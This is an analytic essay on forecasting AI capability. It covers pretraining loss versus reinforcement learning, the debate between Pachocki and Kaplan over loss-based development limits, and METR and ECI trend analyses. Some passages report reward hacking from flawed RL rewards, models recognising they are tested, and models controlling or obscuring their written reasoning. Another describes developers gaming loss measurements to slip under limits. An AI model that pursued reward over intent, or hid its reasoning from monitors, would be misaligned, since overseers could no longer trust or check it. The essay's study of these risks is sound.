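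Three other METR researchers have suggested a possible explanation. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason for longer. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. If OpenAI relied more on this skill before 2026 and more on pretraining afterwards, the capability trend could have stayed steady while its main source changed.

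A developer who wants to forecast capability from loss therefore also needs to know how much RL the model will get and how well the recipe works. Shen and colleagues' formula can account for the amount of RL, but they fitted f and g to a single recipe. A developer using a better recipe would have to fit both again, and even a change in numerical precision can sometimes raise the result substantially, as the ScaleRL experiments showed.

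### Doubts about the loss figures

Some of the apparent stagnation in OpenAI's loss may come from a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart does not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so it can change even if the model predicts the text equally well. For example, if the errors on a piece of code add up to 90, the loss is 0.90 when the old tokenizer splits the code into 100 tokens and 1.00 when the new one splits it into 90 longer tokens.

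This could hide an improvement between GPT-4 and later models, which would weaken Mowshowitz's conclusion about OpenAI's progress since 2023. It matters much less when comparing GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, because all four came after the change.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set of code is small. The difference of 0.002 between o1 and o3 may be noise, but the case against loss as a predictor of capability depends only on the two losses being close. The small sample is a bigger problem for reading a precise trend from the chart. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve, which bends sharply in 2026, might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

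The bend may also be real and have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) notes that the bend coincides with a model codenamed Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied its accumulated ideas and computing power within a few months. If so, loss could have fallen smoothly as compute grew and methods improved, but changed abruptly when plotted against date.

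AECI has weaknesses too. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations but OpenAI's models in their public ones, so the index may overrate Claude relative to OpenAI's models. This doesn't affect comparisons between two OpenAI models, but the choice of benchmarks might. An index full of mathematics and programming, the usual subjects of RL, would favour o3 over GPT-4.5 more than an index of general knowledge would. Outsiders can't check the mix, because most of the benchmarks are internal.

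### Pachocki's case for limits based on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as part of a proposal to slow AI development when necessary. As Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

According to 机器之心, Pachocki sees several advantages in loss. It summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, and it does not saturate as easily as benchmarks, on which models eventually get nearly everything right. It can also give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for. Developers can measure it before starting RL, which Pachocki considers a potentially risky stage.

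This case is stronger if RL mostly builds on what a model learned in pretraining. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) argues that pretraining gives a model its knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness (the software around the model) lets the model apply it. The chess results support part of this, since RL achieved little when it started from a weakly pretrained model. OpenAI found that as loss falls, its models can do a wider range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) adds that models have improved at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity as loss has fallen.

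But even if every advance depends on good pretraining, pretraining loss may not predict when the advance will come. GPT-4o's pretraining was evidently good enough to support much better reasoning, since o1 had the same loss. A regulator who looked only at GPT-4o's loss, though, would not have known how much RL was about to improve reasoning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related problem when he saw OpenAI's chart. "Not one soul upon the Earth", he wrote, had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's coding pass rate, but only on problems that smaller models could sometimes solve, which is easier than predicting when new abilities will appear. Without such predictions, a developer can tell from a falling loss that a model may have gained new abilities, but not whether they include, say, the ability to evade monitoring. Anyone who sets a particular limit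 is therefore partly guessing what models beyond it could do.

Both companies still have good reason to prefer loss to training compute, the basis of most existing thresholds. Kaplan argues that better algorithms have contributed so much to recent progress that compute is now a much worse guide to capability than loss. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, with less than 10^26 FLOP each. Laws in California and New York use that figure to decide which models face the strictest rules.

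### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" and agrees that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because loss doesn't reflect the gains from RL. If the companies had set a limit barring models with a loss below 0.89, it would have stopped GPT-4.5, at 0.876, but allowed the more capable o3, at 0.902.

He also thinks companies could easily manipulate pretraining loss. In examples reported by 机器之心, a developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train partly on an objective other than next-token prediction. Either could make the measured loss worse without making the model worse after RL. Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by doing this. To get a lower score on a capability index, it would have to sell a weaker product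 or lie about the results, which auditors would be more likely to notice.

This objection depends on how the limit works in practice. Outside evaluators who could inspect the training code might catch some of these tricks. But many of them are legitimate design choices, so it would be hard to prove why a company had made these choices.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies to use more RL. They could make up for a smaller, cheaper pretrained model with more RL, or move some next-token training into the RL stage, where the limit would not apply. In the example of models A and B, A would need about 18 times the reference amount of RL compute to match B's 50%. Companies could afford that if RL were a small part of their budget, but it would be very expensive if RL were already a large part. The limit could therefore still slow progress, at least until someone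 found a better RL recipe.

Kaplan believes that this shift would make models less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and if the reward in one of them is flawed, intense training can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of what the developer wanted. He also compared four Claude models that went through post-training together. An automated audit scored how often they behaved in misaligned ways, with lower scores being better:

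| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining did better, but Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may partly explain why it behaved better.

Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because people have less to monitor if a model can do more without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan acknowledges this risk but replies that better pretraining will also improve the models used for monitoring. On balance, he thinks limiting pretraining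 while leaving RL unrestricted would be more dangerous.

His alternative is to keep loss as an early warning and also measure the finished model. Companies would track a capability index such as ECI, test whether models can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved humans remain. Outside evaluators would test internal models with access similar to that of staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this arrangement.

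A capability index has the drawback that a developer can measure the full effect of RL only after doing the RL. Kaplan's plan therefore also includes a waiting period, which would give evaluators some days to test a newly trained internal model before the developer could use it for research into more capable AI.

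## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities, and do they appear suddenly?

If RL only makes a model's existing abilities more reliable, pretraining sets the limit on what RL can achieve. A developer could find that limit before starting RL by letting the pretrained model attempt each problem many times and counting the problems it solves at least once. But if RL creates new abilities, this test will miss them. Researchers have found evidence for both views. They have also trained models that solved almost no problems for hundreds of steps and then quickly learned to solve nearly all of them, so it matters whether such sudden gains can be predicted.

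### Base models with many attempts

Researchers usually compare models by pass@k with a large k, which they call coverage. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage for open models before and after RL. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt, but as k grew to the tens or hundreds, the base models (the models before RL) caught up and overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. The pattern was the same for programming and for problems with images.

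In another of their runs, the pass rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen. Before RL, a model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 1%. RL raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, so the average pass rate rises from 10.5% to 45%. But the original model had a 92% chance of solving B at least once in 256 attempts, so average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

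A model that gets hundreds of tries at a numerical answer may get it right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and for five of six on AIME 2024. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

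They concluded that the RL-trained models were using reasoning that the base models could already produce. They checked this on only two problems, by measuring how likely a base model was to write the RL-trained model's answers, and found that it was likely to write them. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a related pattern for factual questions, where RL-trained models had a clear lead with up to 64 attempts but the gap narrowed by 256.

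Even if RL did nothing more than this, its effects could be large. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model completes the task on about 1% of attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model completes the task on about 82% of attempts. Someone who had tried the original model a few times would probably have concluded that it couldn't do the task.

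### Where coverage widened

Another 2025 study, *ProRL* by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reported that prolonged RL widened coverage. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) says this widening occurred on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, where the base model performed poorly.

Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in a single model. They gave Qwen3-14B-Base 1,024 attempts at each problem in six benchmarks, before and after 200 steps of RL on mathematics.

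| Benchmark | Pass rate before RL | Pass rate after RL | Pass@1024 before RL | Pass@1024 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
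| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Coverage also fell on all three mathematics benchmarks after training for a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, so it fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons. But most of these changes are small. The drop on MATH500 is six problems out of 500. Each AIME has only 30 problems, and Qwen's coverage changed by two problems in each year. For three of those four problems, the change depended on one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts, which could easily be chance. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so a model with 1,024 attempts could get almost every question right by guessing.

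The gain is much larger on BoxNet, a puzzle in which the model plans how to move coloured boxes to their targets. When Cheng and colleagues added coding problems to Qwen's training, coverage rose to 67%. For Gemma, it rose from 16% to 30%, although the pass rate fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. After training only on mathematics, Gemma went from 0 to 749 correct answers in 1,024 attempts on one BoxNet problem.

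Coverage therefore tended to widen where the base model rarely succeeded, which agrees with *ProRL*, and to shrink slightly where it already solved nearly everything. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL could produce both results only by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has. Pass@1024 depends mostly on problems with a success rate near 1 in 1,024. For example, if RL raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from 10% to 87%, so coverage grows even though the model could already sometimes solve the problem before RL.

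RL can also make a model lose an ability. The Qwen base model solved one programming problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but after RL on mathematics and coding, every program it wrote for that problem was too slow. RL can thus replace one skill with another in language models, as it did in Craftax when agents stopped fighting and entered the dungeon instead.

Cheng and colleagues also looked directly for new strategies. They sampled 16 answers per question from Qwen before and after RL and used another language model to sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that was missing from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that a strategy was new, since a strategy that the base model used 1% of the time would usually not appear among them.

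### DELTA-Code

The clearest case of an ability that seemed to appear with no earlier sign of it comes from DELTA-Code, Sun and colleagues' collection of artificial programming problems. Some are based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

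They used 742 of these puzzles for training and 100 for testing. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts. The researchers then tried three ways of training it:

1. They rewarded only programs that passed every test case. No program did, so the model learned nothing.
2. They rewarded programs for the share of test cases they passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no program passing every case.
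3. They used this partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every case. The pass rate then climbed rapidly, and the trained model solved all the test puzzles.

Sun and colleagues call the climb grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long period without apparent progress. A score that gives partial credit would not have predicted it, because that score had stopped rising while the model still failed at almost every puzzle. In pretraining, by contrast, many apparent jumps disappear under such a score.

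The warm-up was not always necessary. In a second experiment, the same model wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls and trained with the pass-or-fail reward from the start. It could sometimes solve the easiest problems before RL. Performance stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% around step 200. The trained model could then combine skills it had practised separately, such as simulating a moving container and gravity together. It solved 60–70% of the problems in several such combinations, compared with almost none before RL. It still failed at problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a starting position from which the ball would repeat its path exactly.

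This was a new ability for any practical purpose, but the original model's success rate may not have been exactly zero. It failed all 128 attempts on each of 100 puzzles, and from those 12,800 failures we can say with 95% confidence only that its average success rate was below about 0.023%, or 1 in 4,300. No finite number of samples can distinguish an impossible solution from a very unlikely one (Qu 2026, *Primitives and Paths*). For forecasting, it is more useful to ask how rare a success can be before RL fails to find it.

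### Why the climb looks sudden

In GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if all of its attempts fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^16. That chance is 0.16% (about one problem in 600) when p is 0.0001, 15% when p is 0.01, and 81% when p is 0.1.

Progress can therefore speed up without any change in how the model learns. In a simple model of this, the pass rate grows at a speed proportional to p(1 − p):

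dp/dt = r · p(1 − p)

Here t is the number of training steps and r is a constant. The factor p makes growth slow while successes are rare, and 1 − p makes it slow again when few failures remain. The solution is a straight line in the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + r · t

where p₀ is the pass rate at the start. Going from 0.0001 to 0.01 raises the log-odds by 4.6, and so does going from 0.01 to 0.5. The two climbs take equally long, but on an ordinary chart the first is almost invisible. The table shows an invented run in which the log-odds rise by 1 every 100 steps.

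| Training step | Log-odds | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.2 | 0.01% |
| 230 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 460 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 690 | −2.3 | 9% |
| 920 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,150 | 2.3 | 91% |
| 1,380 | 4.6 | 99% |

A developer who tracked only the pass rate would see it stay near zero for 460 steps, then rise from 9% to 91% between steps 690 and 1,150. With accurate measurements of the first two rates, the developer could draw a line through their log-odds and predict a 50% pass rate at step 920. In the terms used earlier, progress in this run is smooth and predictable, but whether it is gradual depends on how long 460 steps take.

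In real runs, the log-odds need not rise in a straight line. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the average learning signal in GRPO shrinks in proportion to the pass rate as successes become rare. If the log-odds rise at a speed proportional to p(1 − p), as in the simplest form of RL on a choice between two actions, the pass rate takes about 90 times as long to climb from 0.01% to 1% as from 1% to 50%. The flat stretch is then much longer than with a straight line, and the rise is more abrupt by comparison. Under this assumption, the log-odds rise faster and faster until the pass rate reaches 50%, so a developer who extended a straight line from the flat stretch would expect the rise too late. Even with the slope measured at a pass rate of 1%, the line would predict more than four times the actual number of steps to reach 50%.

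ScaleRL's curve was so smooth partly because it showed the average over 1,000 problems, which can hide jumps on individual ones. Sun and colleagues make the same point about mathematics and coding benchmarks in general, where the average mostly reflects easier problems rather than the few that a strong model can't solve at all.

The mix of difficulties also affects learning itself. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer that has to carry out a chain of operations and gets a reward only for the right final result. If the training set contains chains of many lengths, practice on short ones makes slightly longer ones solvable, and progress is steady. If there is a large gap between one length and the next, progress stalls for a long time and then jumps. In the paper's multiplication experiments,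 models trained on a smooth range of number lengths likewise improved steadily, while those trained on a few widely spaced lengths showed long plateaus, some of which never ended. Whether RL looks smooth therefore depends partly on which problems the developer collects.

### Counting successes before training

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested whether a developer can use a model's success rate before RL to predict a sudden gain. They trained small language models from scratch on a text puzzle. A key usually opens a locked chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. A player whose key has failed twice should normally switch to the hammer. The researchers controlled how often the training games showed this switch, then ran RL with a pass-or-fail reward.

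There were nine kinds of obstacle, each with its own usual tool, and most runs learned to switch tools for all of them or for none. Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch for all nine, 138 for none, and 19 for some. In the runs that failed, RL usually made switching even rarer, because it kept rewarding use of the key.

The researchers could predict a run's odds of learning to switch tools from the number of successful groups they expected over the whole run, which they calculated before RL began. A group is a set of attempts at one problem, and it succeeds if at least one attempt switches tools and wins. When they expected about 10 successful groups, one run in ten learned to switch. This rose to half of runs at about 35 groups and nine in ten at about 80. Where the switch was so rare that no run had learned it, they increased the training budget four- or eightfold. Their formula predicted 15.1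 successes in 20 runs, and 15 succeeded.

The threshold of 35 comes from these models, which had at most 85 million parameters, and it changed with the learning rate and model size. It can still illustrate how strongly the starting pass rate matters. The DELTA-Code runs used 48 problems per step, with 16 attempts at each. If the pass rate stayed constant, such a run would reach 35 successful groups after about 5 steps at a pass rate of 0.01 and about 456 steps at 0.0001.

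How much larger models gain from RL also depends on their starting success rate. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before RL and, after a 40-step plateau, rose to 99.9%. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5% and reached only 10%. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before RL, and it did not learn to produce it.

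Developers can use this idea to choose which version of a model to train further. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) proposes choosing the version with the best pass@k at a large k, rather than the best current accuracy, because pass@k better predicts the result after RL.

### What a test with many attempts can miss

Measuring rare successes in advance works best when a program can check the answers, guessing rarely succeeds, and each attempt takes little compute. Even then, the test may include too few attempts. After 1,024 failures on a problem, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.29%. At that rate, about one in every 22 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success.

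An RL run also makes far more attempts than most tests. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, Qwen made 8,192 attempts per step, or about 1.6 million over 200 steps. Suppose many training problems require the same unusual skill, and the model applies it successfully on 1 attempt in 10,000. A test with 1,024 attempts would show no success 90% of the time, while the run would produce about 160 successes even if the model never improved. A developer can reduce this mismatch by pooling attempts on many problems that need the skill, as long as someone has already identified it.

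The starting success rate is also a poor guide to what a better reward could achieve. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which it initially solved on 4% of attempts. Training raised this to 10% with a pass-or-fail reward and to 92% with partial credit for five intermediate results. The case was unusually favourable because the researchers already knew the solution and built the reward around it. But the DELTA-Code result also depended on partial credit, and someone who knew only that pass-or-fail training had failed would have underestimated what RL could do.

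Qu suggests testing a task's component skills as well as complete solutions. In experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, some models could reliably perform every component skill but never produced a complete solution during RL, so RL didn't improve them. After a little supervised training on how to combine the components, RL brought large gains. Before that training, a test of the components would have shown that the models were close to solving the tasks, even though they produced almost no complete solutions.

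Component tests are not fully reliable either. Sun and colleagues found a harder family of *Manufactoria* puzzles that the model never learned, even with partial credit. When they replaced the warm-up with practice on other puzzles, practice on recognising patterns led to near-complete mastery of the original family, but practice on comparing numbers, which was about as difficult, did not. They could explain the difference afterwards by how similar the puzzles were, but a developer would have had to judge that similarity in advance to predict the result.

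Skills can also spread to problems on which the model has never used them. In one of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during RL. Its probability of switching to that tool on that obstacle still rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned a general habit of switching from other kinds of obstacle. Counting past successes on that obstacle alone would not have predicted the increase.

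Long tasks are the hardest to test in advance. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a 100-step task on about 1 attempt in 38,000. A developer would need more than 100,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, which would take over 100 billion tokens at a million tokens per attempt. RL on such a task would also be difficult because successes are so rare. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that in the worst case, a method that learns only from final outcomes may need exponentially many scored attempts to improve much on the base model. So when a model succeeds too rarely for developers to measure the ability, it often also succeeds too rarely to learn from a pass-or-fail reward, but partial credit or practice on shorter tasks can bring the ability within reach during the run.

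For that reason, a developer may get more warning from the run itself than from a test beforehand. During the long flat stretch in DELTA-Code, the model made 768 attempts per step. At a success rate of 0.1%, the developer would see about three successes every four steps, without extra testing. This works only for abilities that the run rewards. Gemma's improvement on BoxNet came from training on mathematics, so the training records would have contained no box puzzles to count.

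## Did overall AI progress stay on trend when reinforcement learning was scaled up?

In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained with RL to reason at length before answering. Other leading developers soon used RL in the same way. We can use the results to test whether trends from the pretraining era are a good guide to later progress. If they are, someone who extended them in 2024 should have been roughly right about 2026.

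The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon both go back far enough to compare progress before and after reinforcement learning was scaled up, and progress sped up on both. Extending the old ECI trend to November 2026 gives a score about 28 points below the actual best score that month. After the speedup, though, ECI progress was quite regular for most of the period up to then.

### How the two measures work

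ECI combines 41 benchmarks and puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, according to Epoch AI. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150.

METR measures progress in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long skilled people took to complete them. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One that takes about an hour is writing a program to convert data from one format to another, and the longest take a working day or more. For each model, the researchers then fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

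P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

From 2019 to early 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024, but they had few models from that period.

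### Finding a trend break

Scores always scatter around a line, so some stretches look steeper than others by chance. To test for a real change, Epoch AI took the 17 models that had set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted a line with one bend:

ECI(t) = a + b · t + c · max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b until the date τ and b + c after it. The researchers tried 5,000 dates for τ and kept the one with the smallest total squared error, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

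A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more adjustable numbers. Epoch AI therefore compared them using two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, which penalise each extra number. The bent line did better on both, with odds of about 13 to 1 in its favour by AIC and about 6 to 1 by BIC. When the researchers resampled the 17 points at random, allowing repeats, the bent line still did better 90% of the time by AIC and about 80% by BIC.

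The speed-up is fairly well established, but its size is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes. The same method gives a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

The April date looks odd, because the first reasoning models came out five months later, and even the interval for the break, March 2023 to August 2024, ends before their release. One likely explanation is that the formula allows a bend but no jump. If the record jumped in September 2024 and also rose faster from then on, the best continuous line would have to steepen before then. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, which show the size of this effect. The reasoning line is already 4.7 points above the other on 12 September 2024. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, about seven months before the first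 reasoning models came out.

### Which measures accelerated

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dealt with this problem by comparing eight kinds of curve, including a single straight line, an exponential, and two unconnected lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured how well it predicted the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. They applied this to four measures:

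| Measure | Accelerated? |
|---|---|
| ECI | Yes |
| METR's time horizon (logarithm) | Yes |
| An index of several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| An index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks | No |

Across the three measures that accelerated, separate straight lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models had. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted individual measures nearly as well. These curves imply that progress will keep accelerating, whereas the two lines imply steady progress from now on.

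WeirdML V2 shows no acceleration, possibly because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in RL. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in slope would be hard to detect.

The measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these subjects, which are the easiest for RL because programs can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up similarly on tasks harder to check. No measure in the study covers such tasks separately, so the doubling may be limited to the subjects best suited to RL.

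The timing also can't isolate the effect of RL, because within a few months developers increased RL, let models write out long reasoning, and used more compute on each answer. They also had to increase RL compute enormously to keep improving the models, as OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 showed. The acceleration therefore resulted from all these changes in method and from how much the companies spent on them.

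### How wrong was the old trend?

Epoch AI estimated that scores rose about 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The non-reasoning trend reaches 135.6 on 27 February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the last model that Epoch AI counts as non-reasoning. Extended at 6.4 points a year, the trend reaches 146.4 on 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174.

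The error is 27.6 points, more than the gap between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6. At the old rate, models would have reached a score of 174 in early 2031, more than four years later than they did. By the time OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the best models had already passed the score that the old trend predicts for November 2026.

The slope of 6.4 points a year may be too low, since Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which included models from before 2023, found 8.3. The table also shows a forecast using 11 points a year, the top of the 90% interval for that estimate. Both forecasts start from GPT-4 Turbo's score in April 2024.

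| Line extended to 9 November 2026 | Forecast | Shortfall | How early 174 arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models, 6.4 a year | 146.4 | 27.6 | 52 months |
| Before April 2024, 8.3 a year | 149.2 | 24.8 | 36 months |
| Before April 2024, upper estimate of 11 a year | 156.0 | 18.0 | 20 months |
| First year of reasoning models, 14.0 a year | 167.9 | 6.1 | 5 months |

Even the most generous version of the old trend predicts a score that is far too low. The last row instead uses a line through the six models that set records between September 2024 and August 2025, from o1-mini to GPT-5. That line predicts a score of 162.0 for 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. A forecaster who had noticed the new trend could have predicted the best score ten months ahead to within half a point.

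The change also showed up quite soon. OpenAI's o1-mini was high but still within Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the old trend. By December 2024, o1 was more than three points above the top of that interval. Nobody could have made these comparisons in 2024, though, because GPT-5, one of the two models that fix ECI's scale, came out in August 2025.

### Forecasts of time horizons

People published forecasts based on METR's measure of AI time horizons. The old trend, in which the horizon doubled every 210 days, can be tested by extending it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about 30 minutes. The trend predicts a horizon of 110 minutes by late November 2025. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, was 289 minutes, about ten months ahead of the trend. However, the interval around that estimate is very wide, from 109 to 1,225 minutes,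 and barely includes the predicted 110.

Some forecasters overestimated how much progress RL would bring. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably compelling arguments that greatly scaling up RL would produce an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. Time horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 before that. Greenblatt concluded that progress had sped up somewhat, without any very large jumps.

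The long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January of that year, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24 hours, to allow for a possible speed-up, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which would double to 24 by June at the pace of 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) described the forecasts as already much too conservative.

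But the 12-hour estimate has an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tests gave little evidence of where its ability ended. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing one task could have changed the result to 8 or 20 hours. Lee adds that METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, if anyone suitable agreed to do it. METR still described capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

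The earlier speed-up is better established than the recent estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although an individual model's horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, a bias that remains untested.

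A bigger issue could be that a doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons rose from about 5 to 30 minutes between March 2023 and October 2024, and have been in the harder range above 30 minutes since then. If Fithian is right, the acceleration after October 2024 was probably larger than the doubling times suggest.

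### How large was the jump?

The old ECI trend failed as a forecast, but progress wasn't necessarily discontinuous. AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. In June 2024, the highest ECI score was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0. o1-mini raised it to 136.6 in September, and o1 raised it to 142.7 in December. At the earlier rate of 6.4 points a year, that 12.7-point rise would have taken two years. It took six months, which put models about 18 months ahead of the old trend.

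This was a real step, but it was small compared with AlphaZero's lead of about ten years in Go. It was small even though RL on language models in 2024 fitted Christiano's condition for a jump, sudden effort on a neglected method, quite well. After o1, no new record up to June 2026 beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the new rate.

Most of the 27.6-point error therefore built up gradually. Christiano's case for continuity holds up better than any particular forecast, since he allowed for progress that speeds up. For a developer relying on safety margins, however, the lasting increase in the rate of progress is the more serious change, because a 6-point margin that would have lasted about 11 months at the old rate now lasts about five.

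### Claude Mythos Preview

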